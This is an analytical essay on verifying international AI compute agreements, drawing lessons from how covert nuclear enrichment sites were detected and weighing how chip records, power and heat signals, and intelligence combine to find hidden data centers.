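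Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which countries can sign on top of their ordinary inspection agreements. It requires them to declare some related sites that hold no nuclear material, and it makes visits to suspicious places much easier politically. But inspectors still need to know where to go. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* notes that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every undeclared site.

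Inspectors who enter a building can wipe its surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test it for uranium particles. At Natanz, in Iran, the IAEA found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Investigators linked Iran's supplies to the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market.

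Particles can also show that enrichment has happened without showing where. In 2008, Wood and colleagues described reports of highly enriched uranium on documents from North Korea, although no evidence of an enrichment plant there had emerged. Similarly, the weights of a forbidden AI model can show that it was trained, but not where.

Another approach is to track the material a secret plant needs. Wood and colleagues recommend monitoring uranium hexafluoride before enrichment, material the IAEA had traditionally paid little attention to, so that a hidden plant would struggle to get any. A government could respond by making the gas secretly too, but Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, suggests that air sampling might be better at finding the factories that make the gas than at finding the centrifuges.

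Governments also watch for purchases of specialized parts. This helps only if a country has to buy them abroad, and Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any country could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or restricted materials. Kemp bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies.

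### How Natanz came to light

On August 14, 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group held a press conference in Washington. According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), its spokesman described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, and the front companies that were buying materials and equipment. Iran had started its centrifuge program 15 years earlier.

Lewis (2007) cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that US intelligence had already suspected a secret enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based on satellite images and procurement data. American officials had given the IAEA its exact coordinates weeks before the press conference. The exiles mistakenly called it a fuel production plant. An analyst at a Washington think tank publicly identified it as a centrifuge plant that December.

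There may also have been an informant. Arms Control Wonk (2006) points to a book by the journalist Ron Suskind that says American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of Khan's network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify the customers. If so, someone inside the supply chain may have led analysts to Iran before they knew where in the country to photograph.

By one measure, the discovery came early enough, because other governments had more than three and a half years to respond before Iran began testing its first complete set of 164 linked centrifuges in April 2006. They persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment temporarily, but the talks collapsed and Iran then installed centrifuges underground at Natanz.

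### How Fordow came to light

Iran built its next secret plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. In 2006 the CIA noticed Iran moving an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, the agency's director, Leon Panetta, said in an interview reported in Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Satellite images then showed extensive digging, according to Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, but the mountain was only one of several suspicious sites that Western intelligence agencies were watching.

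American officials took about three years to work out what Fordow was for. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that they did not become highly confident that it was an enrichment plant until 2009. CIA director Leon Panetta credited "multiple sources" without describing them.

American talking points reproduced in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Official Comments Qom Disclosure* put Fordow's intended size at about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a nuclear power station. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, estimates that each centrifuge of the older type Iran used at Natanz does 2 to 3 separative work units (SWU) a year. At that rate, Fordow could have done 6,000 to 9,000 SWU a year, enough for one bomb but only about 5 percent of what a large reactor needs.

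The United States, Britain and France revealed the site on September 25, 2009, and IAEA inspectors visited a month later. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says that construction had begun between 2002 and 2004, five to seven years before the disclosure, and resumed in 2006. The plant was still unfinished, and American officials thought it couldn't start enriching before 2010.

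Iran told the IAEA about Fordow four days before the announcement. American officials said Iran did so only because it knew it had been caught. Inter Press Service disputes this and suggests that Iran built the site as insurance against an American air attack and intended to declare it before bringing in any uranium.

Since Fordow wasn't operating, it had no centrifuge heat or electricity use to detect. The visible clues were the digging and the air defenses, which showed that something important was inside the mountain but not what it was.

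### Plants found late or still missing

North Korea has had no IAEA inspectors since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and published material. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes how the agency identified a second enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The agency had images of the two-story building under construction, and recognized it as an enrichment plant by comparing them with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong-un in June 2026. By the time of the photographs, which showed centrifuges on both floors, the building was finished and equipped.

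Satellites worked much better for tracking an enrichment plant the IAEA already knew about. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that work on a further extension at Yongbyon began in mid-September and its exterior was complete by late October. The IAEA announced this in November.

The most striking failure is at Isfahan, in Iran, where inspectors can't locate an enrichment plant that Iran has admitted exists. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. Iran has not let inspectors see the plant since. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.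 Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that was among the bombing targets. Intelligence agencies may know more than the inspectors do.

Baker's overall verdict is more favorable. The older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but other people exposed the weapons programs behind them, or governments abandoned those programs, before any produced a bomb. The newer system, which includes the Additional Protocol, has no known major failures. But the countries that accept the protocol may be those with the least to hide, and nobody can count the plants that are still secret, so the record doesn't give a detection rate.

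### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI data center uses power more like a diffusion plant than a centrifuge hall. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s uses about 9 GWh, not far below the 12.5 GWh that diffusion needs for one bomb. A 10 MW data center in a 2,000-square-meter building uses 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a diffusion plant and about 30 times as much as a centrifuge hall. At modern efficiency, Fordow's centrifuges would have drawn at most about 50 kW, as much as 40 H100s. Even if Iran's older machines needed ten times as much, the plant would have drawn half a megawatt, compared with 13 MW for the H100 run if it lasted a month. Power and heat could therefore help inspectors find AI sites, even though they were little help in finding centrifuges.

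That advantage may not last long. It took about two decades to get from Oak Ridge to a workable centrifuge, which uses a fiftieth of the electricity. If training methods and chips keep improving at the rates given earlier, the electricity needed to train a model of a given ability will fall fiftyfold in less than three years on the slowest estimate, and in about 17 months on Epoch AI's best guess.

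AI training also leaves less evidence behind than enrichment does. Uranium is radioactive and fairly rare, which Baker says makes it unusually easy to track, and enrichment can leave particles on equipment that inspectors can find years later. A chip that has trained a forbidden model has no such residue. Unless the chip saved logs, as in Shavit's scheme, its owner can erase the disks and make it look the same as a chip that has only served users.

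Foreign intelligence agencies found two secret enrichment plants in Iran even after such plants had lost their strongest physical signal. Supporters of verifying AI without chip records could cite this, but the agencies had procurement data to help them at Natanz, and inspectors everywhere keep accounts of declared uranium. Chip records are the closest equivalent to these sources in AI. Without chip records, inspectors would have to rely more on power, heat and buildings, the kind of evidence that became much weaker when centrifuges replaced diffusion.

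Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties need not be harder than the nuclear problems governments have already managed. However, that conclusion is about treaties that use features built into AI chips, with inspections to confirm that the features are present and working.

Spies could fill some of the gap. According to the American talking points, only the most senior officials in Iran's atomic energy organization knew about Fordow, yet foreign intelligence agencies found it. A large AI project would probably involve more people and a bigger site. But Iran had bought centrifuge technology from a foreign network, so those agencies could watch the sellers and may have had an informant in the network. If China could make all its own AI chips, a secret project there would be more like the homegrown centrifuge program that Kemp describes, because there would be no foreign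 suppliers who could reveal it.

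## How much the signals add up to, with and without chip records

The analysts who suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz had satellite images, procurement data and perhaps an informant. Inspectors looking for a hidden data center would also have to combine several kinds of weak evidence. How much that helps depends mostly on whether one disguise can defeat all of it.

### How detection methods combine

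Suppose that three methods each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently of each other, a violation escapes all three only one time in eight, so together they catch 87.5 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 0.875

But if a single trick defeats all three signals, they all catch the same violations, those by owners who didn't use it, so together they still catch only 50 percent.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose half of violators make little effort to hide, and each method catches 90 percent of them. The other half hide carefully, and each method catches 10 percent. Each method still catches half of all violators, but the three together catch 63.5 percent. They catch nearly all of the careless violators and only 27 percent of the careful ones, who are the most important to catch under a treaty.

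Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful sites, at least one will flag 14 percent, or 189 of the 1,324 lawful data centers in the earlier example. Inspectors could cut this to about ten by visiting only sites that two methods flag. But if each method catches half of violations, inspectors would then catch only half. False alarms aren't independent either, since a cryptocurrency mine could easily set off a power test and a heat test at once.

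### Signals that fail together

Electricity use, waste heat, cooling equipment, construction and orders for electrical transformers all result from putting a lot of chips in one place. An owner who replaces one 10 MW site with a hundred 100 kW sites weakens all of these signals, so for detecting small sites, they work little better together than a single method would.

| What the evidence depends on | Examples | What weakens all of it |
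|---|---|---|
| Size of the site | Power, heat, cooling, construction, electrical equipment | Dividing the chips among many small sites |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, informants | A small, loyal team |
| Money and trade | Loans, contracts, customs records | State funding and domestic suppliers |
| Access to the model | Test scores, watermarks, ancestry tests | Keeping the model in-house |

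The groups overlap a little, because a small site also needs fewer people and less money. But financial and trade records can expose quantities of chips far too small for satellites to find. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 335 H100s at $40,000 each. That many H100s draw less than half a megawatt. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia hardware turned up in a Chinese data center tied to a $14 million loan.

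Both cases involve chips that an American company designed and that had to cross a border. The investigators were in effect compiling chip records from the outside.

Evidence from models doesn't depend on the size of the site. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found fingerprints of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. That would be an exception, because a model doesn't usually reveal the hardware used to train it, and the evidence would still come only after training.

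### The six layers against a hidden site

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared models and outputs came from the declared process, and that they have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a safety test. Inspectors must also check that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Each of the six layers is supposed to cover all four tasks.

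| Layer | What it can reveal | Needs access to chips? | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Yes | Simple versions are common, but checking code that someone has deliberately obscured is an unsolved problem |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Yes | Taps are on sale, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system |
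| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all of a site's activity | Yes | Measurements on A100s and simulated recordings |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything an employee knows | No | Other fields use them, but nobody knows how well they would work here |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees | No | The same |
| National intelligence | Anything informants, hackers or intercepted messages turn up | No | Governments have long used it on weapons programs, with mixed results |

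Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined government could get around the three layers that monitor chips. The three layers that rely on people and intelligence gathering could offer some assurance with little preparation. These assessments apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s would be too small.

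They call the layers "largely independent". That seems mostly right for a known data center, where an operator who forged a chip's logs would still have to make the power readings match. Even there, network taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyze their data, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both.

The layers are much less independent against hidden sites. Nobody can put a tap or a meter on a building that inspectors haven't found. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Baker and colleagues' proposal also tracks chip production and keeps a register of chip locations, and these records would have to expose a hidden site if the chip-monitoring layers couldn't. Whistleblower programs, interviews and informants can all fail against the same loyal team.

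For finding hidden sites, the six layers are closer to two independent ones, chip records and people. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, six independent layers would expose 98 percent of such sites and two would expose 75 percent. Without chip records, the figure would be 50 percent. This slightly understates what intelligence agencies can find, because they can also intercept messages and break into computers, but it is more accurate than treating all six layers as independent.

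### The limit that chip records provide

Only chip records can set an upper limit on what is hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million chips starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which differs from the number of physical chips.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
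| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The count is manageable because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute. "Everyone else" is mostly smaller cloud companies, plus government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. The limit of a million assumes that investigators could trace most of the chips that don't belong to the named companies.

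A million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. Knowing that no more than a million were missing would therefore be useful for an agreement with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since a violator would need nearly all of them in one project to break the limit within a month. It would help little with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about seven hours.

The figure of a million is also a guess, and it may be too low. The 90 percent interval for Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips reaches 1.6 million, so smuggling alone could exceed a million. Epoch AI counts chips from only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so its total would leave out chips from a new Chinese designer.

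Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI works from companies' sales figures, analysts' estimates and press reports rather than serial numbers, and doesn't try to identify which country the chips are in. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors, for example, had a known buyer. Owners also rent chips out. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) excludes both from its estimate that China has just over 5 percent of the world total.

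Chips in transit are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The other four million, which were in warehouses, on trucks or waiting for installation, are four times the supposed limit on hidden chips.

Treaty inspectors with access to factory records, serial numbers and data centers could set a much tighter limit than Epoch AI, an outside organization working from public information.

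### Plan A's estimate of a secret project

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects is the most detailed attempt to predict what could evade chip records. It estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval). The estimate assumes that both China and the United States act competently, and it does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

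The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the percentages give a range of about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median when the plan came out was about 1.5 million, which is what Colossus 2 has today. A project of that median size would draw about 2 GW if it used H100s. If work per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, 2029 chips could do the same work on about 70 MW, which the owner could divide among ten sites of 7 MW each.

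The plan's defenders reply that compute drives progress and that the secret project would have far less of it than everyone else. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while lawful AI research has about 100 million. The plan also holds back improvements in training methods and lets lawful companies add chips instead, because ideas, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

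Critics answer that the absolute amount of compute is what matters. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as an H100. If somebody found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to run more than a million human-level minds. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked what would keep a deal stable once both governments had such a method, since each could secretly run many superhuman systems.

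The estimate is tentative. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a post about further research, that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The estimate also assumes that American officials know fairly well how many chips exist. If China made its own chips and kept the records to itself, outsiders would struggle to produce a range like this.

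### What it means to search and find nothing

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a hidden site, and a search finds nothing. If such searches detect 90 percent of hidden sites, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. If they detect 10 percent, it falls only to 18 percent.

Inspectors need to know what share of the missing chips they have found, and chip records let them measure it. If factory records show that 300,000 chips are missing and inspectors find 240,000 of them, they have found 80 percent. No hidden site can hold more than the remaining 60,000, which would need about seven weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. Without the records, inspectors would know only that they had found 240,000 chips, which might be nearly all of the hidden ones or a tenth of them.

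Baker and colleagues recommend having teams try to defeat proposed verification systems. A friendly government could also hide a real data center to see whether foreign analysts found it. That exercise would give a detection rate for that government's hiding methods, but a rival with more practice or money might hide a data center better.

### A looser limit without factory records

The best defense of using the other signals is that inspectors don't need an exact count. They might get a rough limit from regular inventories, equipment records and insiders.

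Chip inventories could begin soonest. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Repeating the count every few months would show whether chips had left declared sites, so owners couldn't use those sites to stock a hidden one. Inventories would miss chips that went straight from the factory to a hidden site.

To limit how many chips a government could hide, inspectors could estimate the most that a chip factory could have made. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. A factory that processed 10,000 wafers a month would therefore make at most 7.2 million such processors a year, if none were defective. If inspectors knew only that between 20 and 60 percent of them worked, the number of working processors could be anywhere from 1.4 million to 4.3 million. A government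 could declare the lower number and hide up to 2.9 million chips, nearly three times as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for today. The limit would be looser still if the factory also made phone chips.

Insiders could narrow the range. An engineer at a hidden data center can reveal one site, but an accountant at a chip factory might reveal how many chips the whole country has made. But inventories, factory estimates and accountants' information are all ways of reconstructing chip records. They would make up for the loss of official records, but they don't show that inspectors could do without a count of chips.

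One way to estimate what a search has missed without counting chips is the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose that satellites find 40 undeclared sites and informants, working separately, find 30, with 20 sites on both lists. Satellites found 20 of the informants' 30 sites, which suggests that they find two-thirds of all sites, so the total is about 60. The two lists together cover 50 sites, so about ten are still hidden.

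The method works only if the two searches are independent. Small sites are hard for satellites to see and employ fewer people who might talk, so both searches would tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate would be too low. The method also needs a fair number of discoveries, so it is useless against a government with a single hidden site.

### Monitoring without permission

A government that can't rely on another country's records or consent has to collect its own evidence. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that US intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. This is one of 23 recommendations in a report prompted by a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

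IFP doesn't offer this as a substitute for chip records. It also wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold, a consortium of government and industry to build a fully verifiable data center, and intelligence agencies to collect and analyze more information about foreign AI development.

Such agencies might add the most through financial intelligence and by monitoring where AI researchers work. Each method appears in only two of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, whereas seven include a register of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance. Financial intelligence and monitoring researchers don't depend on cooling towers or power lines, and a government could pursue both to some extent without another country's permission.

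Evidence that one country collects in secret is harder to use against a violator. Baker and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of national intelligence, since other countries can't easily check the evidence and collecting it is more adversarial than an agreed inspection. An agency may be convinced it has found a hidden site but unwilling to publish the intercepted message or name the informant who led it there. With foreign chip records, it could at least show its allies how many chips were missing.
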